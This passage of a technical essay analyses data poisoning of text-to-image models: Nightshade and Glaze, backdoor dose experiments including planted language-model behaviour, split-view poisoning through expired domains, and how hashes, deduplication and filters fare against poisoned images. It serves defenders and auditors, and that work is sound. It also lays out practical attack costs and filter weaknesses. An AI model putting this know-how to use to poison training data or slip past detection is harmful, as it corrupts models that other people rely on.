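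*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) extended the attack on single photographs to LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs. The attacker could replace images but not choose their captions, and 1,000 poisoned images changed how the model classified the target photograph 60% of the time. One thousand is over 300 times the three pairs that Carlini and Terzis used. But the dataset was also more than 100 times as large as theirs and the attacker had less control, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from the dataset's size.

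Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

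Without the extra clean zeros, the classifier can learn to predict the false label from the shape of the digit, since every 0 it has seen is labelled 7. Once clean zeros are added, only the patch predicts the false label. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. One model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the planted behaviour, but showed it in 72% of responses to the trigger after they mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind.

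This could matter to artists who use Nightshade. If every poisoned caption contains the illustrator's name and no clean one does, the clean dog pictures may lead the model to connect the cat features with her name instead of the word "dog". Prompts for dogs would then fail only if they included her name. Nobody seems to have tested this. Shan and colleagues drew their captions from a varied web dataset, so their counts probably don't account for this effect.

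#### Unsafe images

Friedrich and colleagues found that proportion mattered in a case without any trigger. The images in question showed things like violence and nudity, and nobody had altered them. The team put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 8 million and into one of 1 million:

| Dataset | Unsafe images | Proportion | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | None | 0% | 16.6% |
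| 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Cutting the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,000 made no significant difference as long as they remained 1.2% of the data. Keeping the number at 96,000 and raising the proportion to 9.6% added 5.6 percentage points.

Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that repetition could also have caused the increase. All the models trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, so they went through the large dataset about three times and the small one about 26 times. The 96,000 unsafe images therefore came up eight times as often in the small dataset. To check, the team trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the proportion of unsafe images added 1.6 points. This favours proportion over repetition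 as the explanation, but it rests on a single training run.

The training schedule may also explain part of the difference from the language-model results. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models for longer, in line with the larger datasets, so adding clean text didn't reduce how many times a model was trained on each poisoned document. In the image experiment the training time was fixed, so a model given a larger dataset was trained on each unsafe image fewer times. An auditor applying either result should therefore ask how many poisoned images there are and how many times the model will be trained on each.

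The two experiments also measure different things. One measures whether a backdoor works, which tends to happen only above a certain dose. Friedrich and colleagues measured the average rate of unsafe output over 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them written to elicit unsafe images. On the safe prompts, the rate stayed around 1% regardless of the training data. Nightshade, like their experiment, has no trigger, but it optimises its samples for maximum effect, so it probably needs a much lower dose to achieve a given effect.

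#### General quality and unlearnable images

Proportion also seems to govern damage to a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training text for language models. They compared each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts clean text, with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase $\Delta$ approximately followed

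$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training time. A simple argument predicts $a = 2$. Training on clean data ends near a minimum of the loss, where a small shift in the weights raises the loss by roughly the square of the shift. If poison shifts the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the damage should grow with $\varepsilon^2$, and halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful signal. Their formula has no minimum number of samples at which the damage begins. It also says nothing about any single concept.

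Unlearnable examples, which are images perturbed so that a model gains nothing useful from training on them, need the largest doses. They generally work only when they make up most or all of the training data, because a model can learn the same content from any clean images that remain. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes a closely related attack on a method that trains a model to give two altered copies of a picture similar features. The perturbation adds an easily matched pattern, so the model can make the two copies' features similar without learning what the picture shows. Clean pictures don't provide this shortcut. An artist who wants to keep a model from learning about dogs at all would need to control nearly every dog picture, while an artist using Nightshade only has to supply enough misleading ones.

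### A running example: 300 poisoned images among 100,000

Suppose a company continues training SDXL on 100,000 new images from the web, and 300 of them are Nightshade images that pair pictures of dogs with the features of cats. Fifteen artists could supply those 300 by contributing 20 each, and one graphics card could make all of them in about eight hours.

The 300 poisoned images are only 0.3% of the new data. But at the word's usual frequency, only about 100 of the other 99,700 images have "dog" in the caption, so about three out of four images captioned "dog" are poisoned. In the closest experiment, Shan and colleagues attacked SDXL with 300 poisoned samples and had a 97% success rate. That is near the best case for the attackers. Fifteen artists working separately, with no pool of captions to choose from, no agreed destination concept and no knowledge of the target model, would probably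 do worse.

A filter has to catch most of the 300 images to make much difference. If it catches half, 150 remain, and the results for 100 and 200 samples suggest the attack would still succeed about nine times in ten. If it catches 250, the remaining 50 could still give a success rate of 70% to 80%. Even with 92% recall, the remaining 24 images might cause the model to generate many malformed dogs.

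Filtering out even a small number of poisoned images can produce many false positives. A filter with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 270 poisoned images and 9,970 clean ones, for a precision of 2.6%. If the company checks only images captioned "dog", the filter would flag the same 270 poisoned images but only about 10 clean ones. But the company can only do this if it already suspects that someone is attacking "dog".

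The company could instead add clean dog pictures. By the 2% formula, 300 poisoned samples are just enough for a 90% success rate against 15,000 related clean images, so the company would need more than 15,000 to lower that rate. But the formula comes from training from scratch, and nobody has tested it on continued training. In that case the base model has already been trained on dog pictures, so fewer new clean ones might be enough.

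## Controlling where the images come from

Filtering out nearly all of 300 poisoned images is hard, so a trainer gains a lot if fewer of them reach the filter. How many she can keep out depends on how they get in.

### How altered images reach a dataset

Most perturbed images probably enter training data through the ordinary scraping described earlier. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) traces this process for CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs.

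The date of a crawl affects whether it can include treated images. CommonPool's addresses come from crawls between 2014 and 2022, and the large LAION and COYO lists came out in 2022 or earlier. Glaze, the older of the two tools, was released in March 2023, so the builders of these lists can't have collected images treated with the public release of either tool, though a company that runs its own crawl in 2026 could. By Aubin and colleagues' counts, LAION, COYO and Conceptual 12M (a list from 2021) supply 71 million of MONET's 103.8 million images, and another 13.8 million are AI-generated. If the illustrator posted her Nightshade dog at a new address in 2024, it could have entered MONET only through a newer source, such as the Flickr list Megalith-10M from June 2024.

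TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a protest movement in which people upload altered material on purpose. Website owners can also target scrapers directly. According to TRT World, a tool called Kudurru detects bulk downloading and lets a site's owner block the scraper or send it pictures that don't match its request. Sending the wrong pictures produces dirty-label poison, because the scraper stores them with the original captions. More than a thousand sites had joined by the time of that report, shortly before Nightshade's release.

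An attacker can also take control of a web address that a published dataset already lists. Older lists tend to be more exposed to this.

### Links that change after someone has checked them

LAION, COYO and CommonPool are lists of image addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright keep maintainers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls an address decides which file it returns. A maintainer may have checked a harmless photograph in 2021, but a user may get a different file from the same address in 2026. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., first posted in 2023) uses the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap.

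They measured one simple cause of the problem. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and someone else can then register them. The new owner controls every listed image on the domain, though not the captions. The team looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022 to see which had expired, and checked which of those were for sale:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Minimum share buyable for $1,000 |
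|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% |

An attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Even a new list can be exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and some of its domains had already expired on the day it was released.

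The simulated attack on LAION-400M described earlier needed only 1,000 replaced images. Replacing the same number could also make Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe, with a success rate above 90%.

Corrupting a common concept would be much harder. If 0.1% of LAION-400M's captions contain "dog", as in LAION-Aesthetic, that is about 408,000 captions, and an attacker would need about 8,000 poisoned images under the 2% formula. An attacker who controlled 0.05% of the dataset would control only about 200 images with dog captions, if dogs are as common on expired domains as elsewhere. The cheap attack is therefore a threat mainly where a small, fixed number of samples is enough, as with a single target image or a backdoor.

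People were still downloading the images on these lists, so the risk was practical. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

They found no evidence that anyone had done so. They searched for domains that had both changed hands and begun to serve different images. One domain in CC3M met both conditions, but it belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. No domain in LAION-400M met both. About 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed measurably by August 2022, nine months after release, so a changed file alone is not a sign of an attack. The search couldn't have found an artist who replaces her own old files with treated copies, because her domain doesn't change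 hands.

### Content hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. In practice, changing even one byte changes the code. If the maintainer publishes the hash of each image along with its address, a user can discard every download whose hash doesn't match.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en and CC3M, published hashes of their images. Carlini's team also added a check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. However, according to the program's PyPI page, the check is off by default and some images that fail it are still good. COYO has only perceptual hashes, which are deliberately less strict. Three more datasets appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, without cryptographic hashes.

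Requiring images to match their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. In 2023 the researchers downloaded CC3M again and compared it with original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. Websites resize, crop and recompress their pictures all the time, and a strict hash check can't distinguish these changes from tampering. It would have rejected 62% of the images that were still available. A newer list should lose less, since its files have had less time to change.

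A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so it stays nearly the same when the picture is recompressed or slightly resized. But an attacker can design an image to match a given hash, and a Nightshade image might match the original's hash without being designed to. Aubin and colleagues use a perceptual hash that keeps only the coarsest visual structure, which a faint perturbation may barely alter. If the illustrator replaced an old painting with its Nightshade version at the same address, an exact hash check would reject the new file, but a perceptual one might well accept it.

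A matching exact hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since collection. If the list dates from before March 2023, a match practically rules out Glaze and Nightshade, though not older kinds of poison. For a fresh crawl, a match doesn't show whether the image was clean when collected.

### Frozen snapshots

A team that stores the images when it checks them avoids the problem of changing links and loses no images to recompression. The main technical drawback is the storage required. According to PyPI, one download of 5.8 billion LAION-5B images took ten machines a week and filled 240 terabytes. That is only about 41 kilobytes per image, so full-resolution copies would need far more space. MONET's ready-made latents also work as a snapshot.

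Freezing a dataset also preserves any bad images in it. Hong and colleagues recount that LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned list in August 2024. Anyone who had already stored the images had to delete the bad ones separately. Similarly, a snapshot from 2022 may contain the illustrator's untreated paintings, and nothing she does to her website now will affect that copy.

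Sites that anyone can edit pose a different risk, because a snapshot may capture vandalism before a moderator reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have affected 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. They recommend copying articles in random order, or waiting before finalising the snapshot. On English Wikipedia, moderators revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting would help with visibly wrong pictures, but moderators are unlikely to notice a Nightshade image.

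### Limits per domain and per concept

A trainer can limit how many images any one website supplies. This reduces what an attacker gains from taking over a large site, but it also discards a lot of data, because a few sites host a large share of web images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong et al., 2025) found that 50 domains host about 45% of the English-language image-text pairs in two subsets of CommonPool. If no domain could supply more than 0.5% of the original collection, the 50 largest could supply at most 25% between them, and the trainer would lose at least a fifth of her data.

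Much of that loss would do little to improve security. Pinterest's image servers hold pictures from huge numbers of unrelated people, and a limit on the domain doesn't distinguish between them. The lists also record where the image file is stored, not the page that displayed it, so the limit often applies to a hosting company. An attacker with many small sites would stay below the limit anyway.

No published work seems to have tested limits per concept. The running example suggests that a simple limit would do little against Nightshade. The company has about 400 images captioned "dog", of which 300 are poisoned. If it keeps 100 at random, about 75 of those will be poisoned, the same proportion as before.

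Limiting each artist to five dog pictures works better. The 15 artists would contribute 75 poisoned images, while most of the 100 clean ones would remain if they come from many people. Poison would fall from three-quarters of the dog images to a little over 40%. But Shan and colleagues' results for 50 and 100 samples suggest that 75 could still corrupt the concept most of the time. The company would also need to know who uploaded each picture, which a list of image addresses doesn't include.

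Carlini and colleagues mention a stricter rule of trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. This would make poisoning more work, but it would also throw out most original artwork, which may appear on only one or two pages.

### Licensed sources

A trainer who buys or chooses licensed images has fewer suppliers, and sometimes a contract with them, but may have to give up most of the data. Hong and colleagues point out that CommonPool's open licence covers the table of addresses, not the pictures, and lists such as LAION have the same limitation. The clearest example of openly licensed pictures in MONET is Common-Catalog, which has 11 million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr. A trainer who used only those would lose 89% of MONET, or 76% if she also kept the AI-generated images.

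Excluding a few known sources removes far fewer images. MONET's blocklist of stock-photo providers and similar sites removed 2.42 million images, about 2% of the pool at that stage. However, the blocklist was designed to exclude restrictive suppliers, not poisoned images.

A licensed image can still be poisoned, since anyone can perturb a photograph and release it under an open licence. A saboteur might do that, but an artist who uses Nightshade to protest against unlicensed training has little reason to. Using only licensed sources is therefore probably better at keeping out images poisoned in protest than those poisoned by saboteurs.

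### Opt-outs

Artists who perturb their images generally don't want companies to train on them, so respecting opt-outs should remove a larger share of poisoned images than of clean ones. It also gives the artists what they asked for. Nobody seems to have measured what share of Nightshade images carry an opt-out, and it may be modest, because an artist who posts on a large platform often can't change the site's settings.

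The signals come in several forms, and common tools check only some of them. A website can publish a robots.txt file, which lists where automated visitors may go. Common Crawl follows these files, but many sites added restrictions on AI crawlers only after 2023, too late for CommonPool's crawls. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's downloader doesn't check the current files. It does follow a "noai" instruction sent with an individual image, although a setting documented on PyPI turns this off.

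How many images are lost depends on which signals the trainer accepts, such as copyright notices or terms of service. In Lee and colleagues' larger subset, 2.55% of English-language images had a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata. Terms of service affect far more images. Sites whose terms prohibit scraping supplied 60% of the images from the 50 largest domains, which is about 27% of all the English-language images, and smaller sites would add to that. These figures don't show whether any of the signals legally binds a trainer.

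### How many perturbed images are in use

The University of Cambridge puts downloads of the two tools at almost nine million, far more than the 1.6 million that Ben Zhao gave for Glaze alone in TRT World's earlier report. Interest has clearly grown, but downloads don't measure how many treated images people post, since one person may download each new version and never post a treated picture, while another may treat a whole portfolio. Most of the images that are posted may also never reach a given training set.

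Nobody seems to have published a count of Glaze or Nightshade images in any real training dataset, or documented a case in which such images damaged a production model. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper, and TechRadar's article from August 2026 gives no example either. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because companies rarely disclose their training data and a model may draw a subject badly without having been poisoned.

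Exposure probably varies widely between concepts. If one million Nightshade images reached a dataset of 600 million, they would make up 0.17% of it and, if spread evenly, far less than 2% of the images for most concepts. But artists post a lot of anime and few pictures of dishwashers. By the earlier estimate, about 4,300 well-coordinated images would be enough to corrupt "anime", which is less than half a percent of that million. There is no evidence that artists coordinate in this way.

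An auditor can check one concept without knowing the share of perturbed images in the whole dataset. If she examines $n$ random images related to "anime" with a reliable detector and finds no perturbation, she can be about 95% confident that the true share is below $3/n$. Ruling out a share of 2% therefore takes 150 images, while ruling out 0.01% across a whole dataset would take 30,000. She needs more images in both cases if the detector misses some perturbations. If training continues on a new batch, she needs to check that batch separately.

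## What deduplication and ordinary quality filters catch

Dataset builders usually remove repeated copies of the images they collect, to save computation and to keep models from memorising pictures that recur thousands of times. This also keeps a poisoned image that appears in 20 places from counting as 20 samples.

### How programs find copies

The simplest deduplication programs compare web addresses or exact hashes, so they miss any copy that a website has recompressed and posted at a new address.

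The perceptual hash that Aubin and colleagues used for MONET turns the image grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and describes it as a sum of wave patterns. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and records in one bit whether each pattern's weight is above or below the median. Two images count as copies if few of their 64 bits differ. Some unrelated pictures have nearly the same hash. Photographs of a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, each on a plain background, differed by a single bit. But cropped or mirrored copies can differ as much as unrelated pictures do.

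Embedding similarity copes better with cropping and mirroring. An embedding is an array of numbers that a trained network computes to summarise a picture. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, use embeddings as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding for every image.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into 50,000 groups of similar pictures.
3. Within each group, the program compares every pair. It treats two images as duplicates if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, is at least $1-\varepsilon$.
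4. From each set of duplicates, it keeps the image least similar to the centre of the group and deletes the rest.

The grouping makes the method practical. For 440 million LAION images, it cuts the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion, although the method misses copies that fall in different groups. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00095, which is very strict, 30% of the images had at least one duplicate, and at 0.03 half of them did. The repetition was very uneven, with one group containing about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag.

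The method is still in use. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar step that removed about 30% of Nvidia's training video data.

For MONET, Aubin and colleagues instead used SSCD, a network trained to recognise altered copies, and treated two images as copies if their similarity was at least 0.75. This caught crops, mirror images and recoloured versions that the perceptual hash had missed. But SSCD is largely insensitive to text inside pictures, and for two unrelated bar charts made from the same template, the similarity was 0.92.

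### One poisoned image or 300 different ones

All three methods reduce identical copies of a poisoned image to one. The perceptual hash and the embeddings should also merge different poisoned versions of the same picture. If the illustrator runs her painting of a sleeping dog through Nightshade 20 times, with a different cat image as the guide each time, she gets 20 different files that all show the same painting. A copy detector will probably keep only one.

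Deduplication also weakens the attack Carlini and Terzis tested on a single photograph, in which the attacker pairs it with several false captions. SemDeDup ignores captions, so it would keep only one of those pairs.

Deduplication does very little against 300 different poisoned pictures. Each Nightshade sample in the experiments by Shan and colleagues started from its own natural photograph, and a copy detector would not treat photographs of 300 different dogs as duplicates. A backdoor patch on 300 different pictures would get through for the same reason. Deduplication therefore forces an attacker to supply a new picture for every sample, which is real work for an illustrator who has to paint them but hardly any for a saboteur who can take photographs from the web.

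Deduplication can delete the clean version of a picture and keep the poisoned one. Suppose the illustrator posted her painting untreated in 2021 and replaced it on her main site with a Nightshade version in 2024, while the old file stayed online elsewhere. A perceptual hash or SSCD would probably match the two files, and the program would then delete one of them. MONET keeps the copy with the higher resolution and appeal score, so if the treated file is larger, it deletes the clean one. SemDeDup keeps the less typical image, which could be either. To use the untreated version, an auditor would have to add a rule, such as keeping the copy with the earlier crawl date. That rule makes sense only as a defence against saboteurs, since an artist who treats her work has made it fairly clear that she doesn't want either version used.

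### Whether removing clean copies helps the poison

If clean images of a concept have many copies and poisoned ones have none, deduplication shrinks only the clean side. Take a concept with 15,000 related clean images and 300 different Nightshade images. By the 2% formula, that is just enough poison for a 90% success rate. The effect of deduplication on the ratio is simple arithmetic:

| Clean images removed as copies | Clean images left | Poison relative to clean | Poison needed under the 2% formula |
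|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | 2.0% | 300 |
| 37% | 9,450 | 3.2% | 189 |
| 50% | 7,500 | 4.0% | 150 |

Abbas and colleagues tested the two removal rates on LAION. But neither they nor Aubin and colleagues ran a poisoning experiment, so the conclusion that poison gets stronger is only an inference from the formula.

There is good reason to expect a smaller effect than the table suggests. When Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models on the deduplicated data, removing 37% of the images caused no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and removing 50% caused a loss of under half a percentage point. The copies evidently added very little to what the model learned. If so, they may also have done little to counteract the poison, and each remaining clean image would count for more than the formula assumes. But a repeated clean picture still pushes the model towards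 real dogs every time it comes up in training, even if it contains nothing new.

The training schedule also matters. In these experiments, every model went through its dataset 32 times, whatever the dataset's size. But if a trainer removes 37% of the data and keeps the number of training steps fixed, each remaining image, poisoned or not, appears about 1.6 times as often.

Deduplication could also lower the share of poisoned images. If artists post every treated picture on three platforms, deduplication removes two-thirds of the poisoned files and perhaps only a third of the clean ones. Whether it removes a larger share of the poisoned or the clean images probably depends on the concept. Abbas and colleagues found that many duplicates were product photographs from several online shops, so deduplication may remove many clean pictures of handbags but hardly any in a little-known art style.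 A trainer could find out for her own data by training two small models, one with poisoned images added before deduplication and one with the same images added after.

Some dataset builders remove more than duplicates. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (Kamal, Rusak and colleagues, 2024) adapts to LAION a method that sorts images into concepts and removes the most typical examples. That would delete many clean, plain photographs of dogs. It might also delete Nightshade images, because Shan and colleagues chose captions that focus tightly on the concept, and such captions probably tend to accompany plain photographs. It is unclear whether the method would remove more of the clean images or more of the poisoned ones.

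### What MONET's filters remove

MONET shows how much a current pipeline discards and why. The middle column below gives Aubin and colleagues' counts. The right-hand column is inferred from how each filter works, because nobody ran poisoned images through the pipeline.

| Filter | Images removed | Removes a poisoned image only if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution and visual appeal, LAION and COYO only | About 2.76 billion | is small or scores badly for appeal |
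| Address and perceptual hash, within each source | 19.7 million | has a copy in the same source |
| LAION's safety revision | 1.29 million | is on the list of withdrawn images |
| Sexual-content classifiers | 1.19 million | looks sexual to any of three classifiers |
| Address and perceptual hash, across sources | 1.94 million | has a copy in another source |
| SSCD | 5.22 million | is an altered copy of another image |
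| Minimum size, remaining sources | 1.86 million | is small |
| Stock-photo blocklist | 2.42 million | comes from a listed site |
| Watermark detectors | 3.36 million | has a visible watermark |

Aubin and colleagues designed these filters to improve picture quality, safety and diversity and to exclude restrictive suppliers. They didn't design them to stop data poisoning, which their paper doesn't discuss. A Nightshade image from the original experiments, at 512 by 512 pixels, just meets the minimum size.

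The filters do work for their intended purpose. The team trained one model on MONET and another on an equal number of randomly chosen images from the unfiltered pool. The MONET model scored better on prompt following, CLIP alignment and visual appeal, so trainers have good reason to use such filters anyway.

These filters can also make more mistakes on art than on other pictures. MONET drops an image if any of its three sexual-content classifiers flags it, which catches more unsafe images than a single classifier would but also causes more false alarms. Aubin and colleagues found that many images near one classifier's cut-off were mild or harmless, with the nudity typically in paintings and sculptures.

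MONET has no alignment filter of its own, but part of its data comes from LAION, which had already been through one. According to Abbas and colleagues, LAION's builders kept only pairs whose CLIP similarity exceeded 0.28. That filter probably removed some dirty-label pairs before MONET's builders downloaded the data.

### Ordinary filters against Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested several filters against their own attack, Nightshade. They assumed that the trainer knows how Nightshade works and has the model that the attacker used to compute the perturbations. They made 300 poisoned samples for each concept and tested both the small model trained from scratch and continued training of SDXL.

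#### Alignment score

An alignment filter drops the pairs whose captions fit their images worst. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean LAION pairs, the filter detected dirty-label poison with 89% recall and 91% precision. On Nightshade images, recall fell to 47% and precision to 63%. Removing the flagged images lowered the attack success rate by less than 4%.

In a dirty-label pair, the picture shows a cat and the caption describes a dog, so CLIP's image and text vectors don't match. Nightshade instead perturbs a picture of a dog so that the generator's encoder $E$ maps it close to a cat. The attacker doesn't optimize the perturbation to change CLIP's output, so CLIP still produces roughly the vector for a dog, which matches the caption.

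Shan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation transfers poorly because the two encoders learned different tasks. CLIP's task depends mostly on the subject of a picture, whereas $E$ has to retain fine detail and may respond more to fine patterns.

Some of the perturbation may still affect CLIP, since the alignment filter caught 47% of the poison and random flagging would catch 10% at the same false positive rate. But Shan and colleagues don't report how the same photographs scored before treatment, so some may have had low scores to begin with. A trainer can check this by scoring a few hundred of her own images before and after applying Nightshade.

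For future work, they also suggest training an alignment model whose image features resemble the generator's, so that a perturbation aimed at one would disturb the other.

The score takes little compute, so it is attractive despite its low recall. MONET already includes a CLIP embedding for every image and the original caption for about 82% of them, so an auditor would only have to process the captions. She should score the original captions because recaptioning replaces the false ones.

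#### Training loss

To apply a loss filter, the trainer runs each image-caption pair through a model she trusts to be clean and flags the pairs for which it predicts the noise badly. If the caption says "dog" but the latent resembles a cat's, the caption misleads the model, so the error should be larger.

This filter also caught 47% of the Nightshade images at a 10% false positive rate, with 73% precision, and removing them lowered the attack success rate by less than 5%. The main obstacle is that many clean pairs in ordinary web data have vague captions or unusual pictures, which also produce high losses. Shan and colleagues add that unusual clean examples help a model with rare cases, so deleting them would probably hurt its quality.

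#### Gradient outliers

The gradient of a training example is the direction in which that example would change the model's weights. Shan and colleagues computed gradients for a dataset with 1% poisoned samples and flagged outliers using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. This detected fewer than 32% of the poisoned samples while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones.

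Part of the reason may be that Nightshade samples resemble one another. They all push the word "dog" towards "cat", so their gradients should form a compact group rather than isolated outliers. Methods that compare samples across the dataset are designed to exploit this grouping.

#### Concept frequency

To attack "dog", someone has to add captions about dogs, so a trainer could look for words that have become unusually common. Shan and colleagues found that natural variation hides most attacks. They drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, compared how often each concept appeared, and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. For more than 91% of the concepts they attacked in the small model, adding 300 poisoned samples changed the concept's frequency by less than 30%.

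This test probably understates what a frequency check can do in continued training. The small model had an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept, so 300 more was a modest increase. In the running example, the 300 poisoned samples raise the count of captions with "dog" from about 100 to 400. Random sampling typically changes a count of 100 by about 10, so a fourfold rise is far outside the normal range. A percentage threshold is also a poor choice, because rare words cause most of the false alarms. A word that appears 20 times in one sample can easily appear 28 times in the next.

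A better rule for a small batch might be to flag any word that appears in at least 50 more captions than expected, since about 50 Nightshade samples can corrupt a concept. Nobody seems to use this rule, and it would also flag harmless changes, because new training data is rarely a random sample of the old. Shan and colleagues point out that concept frequencies change with the news, with fashions and with the country the data comes from. A batch that includes a pet forum, for example, will have more dog captions than expected.

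But the company can drop all 400 images captioned "dog" without proof of an attack. This removes the whole attack, along with about 100 clean images of something SDXL can already draw. Dropping them is much less attractive when training from scratch, because the model would never learn to draw dogs.

An attacker could respond by spreading the captions over related words. Shan and colleagues tested a version of Nightshade that uses captions related to a concept, such as "puppy" for "dog", and 100 samples still corrupted the main concept 84% of the time. Counting related words together would reveal the increase, but it would be less noticeable because the combined count includes more clean samples.

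### The running example with these filters

An alignment or loss filter with 47% recall removes 141 of the company's 300 Nightshade images and leaves 159. At a 10% false positive rate, it also discards 9,970 clean images, so only 1.4% of the 10,111 flagged images are poisoned, far below the 63% and 73% in the paper.

The other filters have the same problem:

| Filter and type of poison | Reported precision | Recall | Left out of 300 | Precision at 0.3% poison |
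|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, dirty-label | 91% | 89% | 33 | 2.6% |
| Alignment, Nightshade | 63% | 47% | 159 | 1.4% |
| Loss, Nightshade | 73% | 47% | 159 | 1.4% |
| Gradient outliers, Nightshade | Not given | Under 32% | Over 204 | Under 1% |

The paper's precision figures look better because poison must have made up a much larger share of the test data. Shan and colleagues don't state the share, but it follows from their other numbers. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $P$ for precision, the earlier precision formula can be rearranged to give the fraction $p$ of poison in the test data:

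$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P}{1-P}\cdot\frac{f}{r}$$

For the alignment filter on Nightshade images, this gives $1.70 \times 0.213 = 0.36$, so about 27% of the test data was poisoned. The same calculation gives about 37% for the loss filter and 53% for the alignment filter on dirty-label poison. These shares are around 90 to 180 times that of the running example. They also differ from one another, so the three precision figures can't be compared directly. Recall and false positive rate are the figures to apply to a real dataset.

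A filter with low precision can still be useful. If the company had received 1,000 dirty-label images instead, the alignment filter would have left 110 and removed a tenth of the clean data. Shan and colleagues saw only weak effects on SDXL from 500 dirty-label samples, so 110 would probably do little. Against Nightshade, the company would lose the same share of clean data for almost no protection, because the 159 remaining samples are still more than enough for the attack to work. About 64% of the images captioned "dog" would still be poisoned after filtering, down from 75%.

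Combining the alignment and loss filters helps somewhat. If their mistakes were independent, dropping every image that either filter flags would raise recall to 72% and leave about 84 poisoned images, but it would also discard 19% of the company's clean data. The attack would probably still succeed around four times in five. Dropping only the images that both filters flag would discard just 1% of the clean data but leave 234 poisoned images. In practice, the filters probably agree more often than they would by chance, so the recall from dropping images that either one flags would be below 72%.

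All of these Nightshade results come from the team that built the attack, which tested it in 2023 and 2024 on models from that time. The team had an interest in showing that the attack survives. It gave the defender full knowledge of the method, but didn't try the customised alignment model it suggested. Aubin and colleagues found that the newer alignment models LongCLIP, SigLIP 2 and Jina-CLIP-v2 handle long captions better than CLIP does, but they didn't test them on perturbed images. A model that is better at matching captions may be no better at detecting Nightshade, because the caption of a Nightshade image fits the picture.

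## Filters that look for groups of poisoned samples

A filter that checks one image-caption pair at a time has little evidence of poisoning when every pair looks normal, which is largely why alignment scores miss over half of Nightshade's images. But a few hundred samples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, and this may leave traces that a program can find by comparing samples with one another.

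Li and colleagues, who developed the filter TraceGuard, describe the push in terms of gradients. In a linear layer of a network, a sample's gradient is the product of two vectors: the layer's input $h_i$ and the error signal $\delta_i$ that training passes back to the layer's output. For $n$ poisoned samples that carry the same attack pattern, the squared length of the average gradient is

$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle \delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

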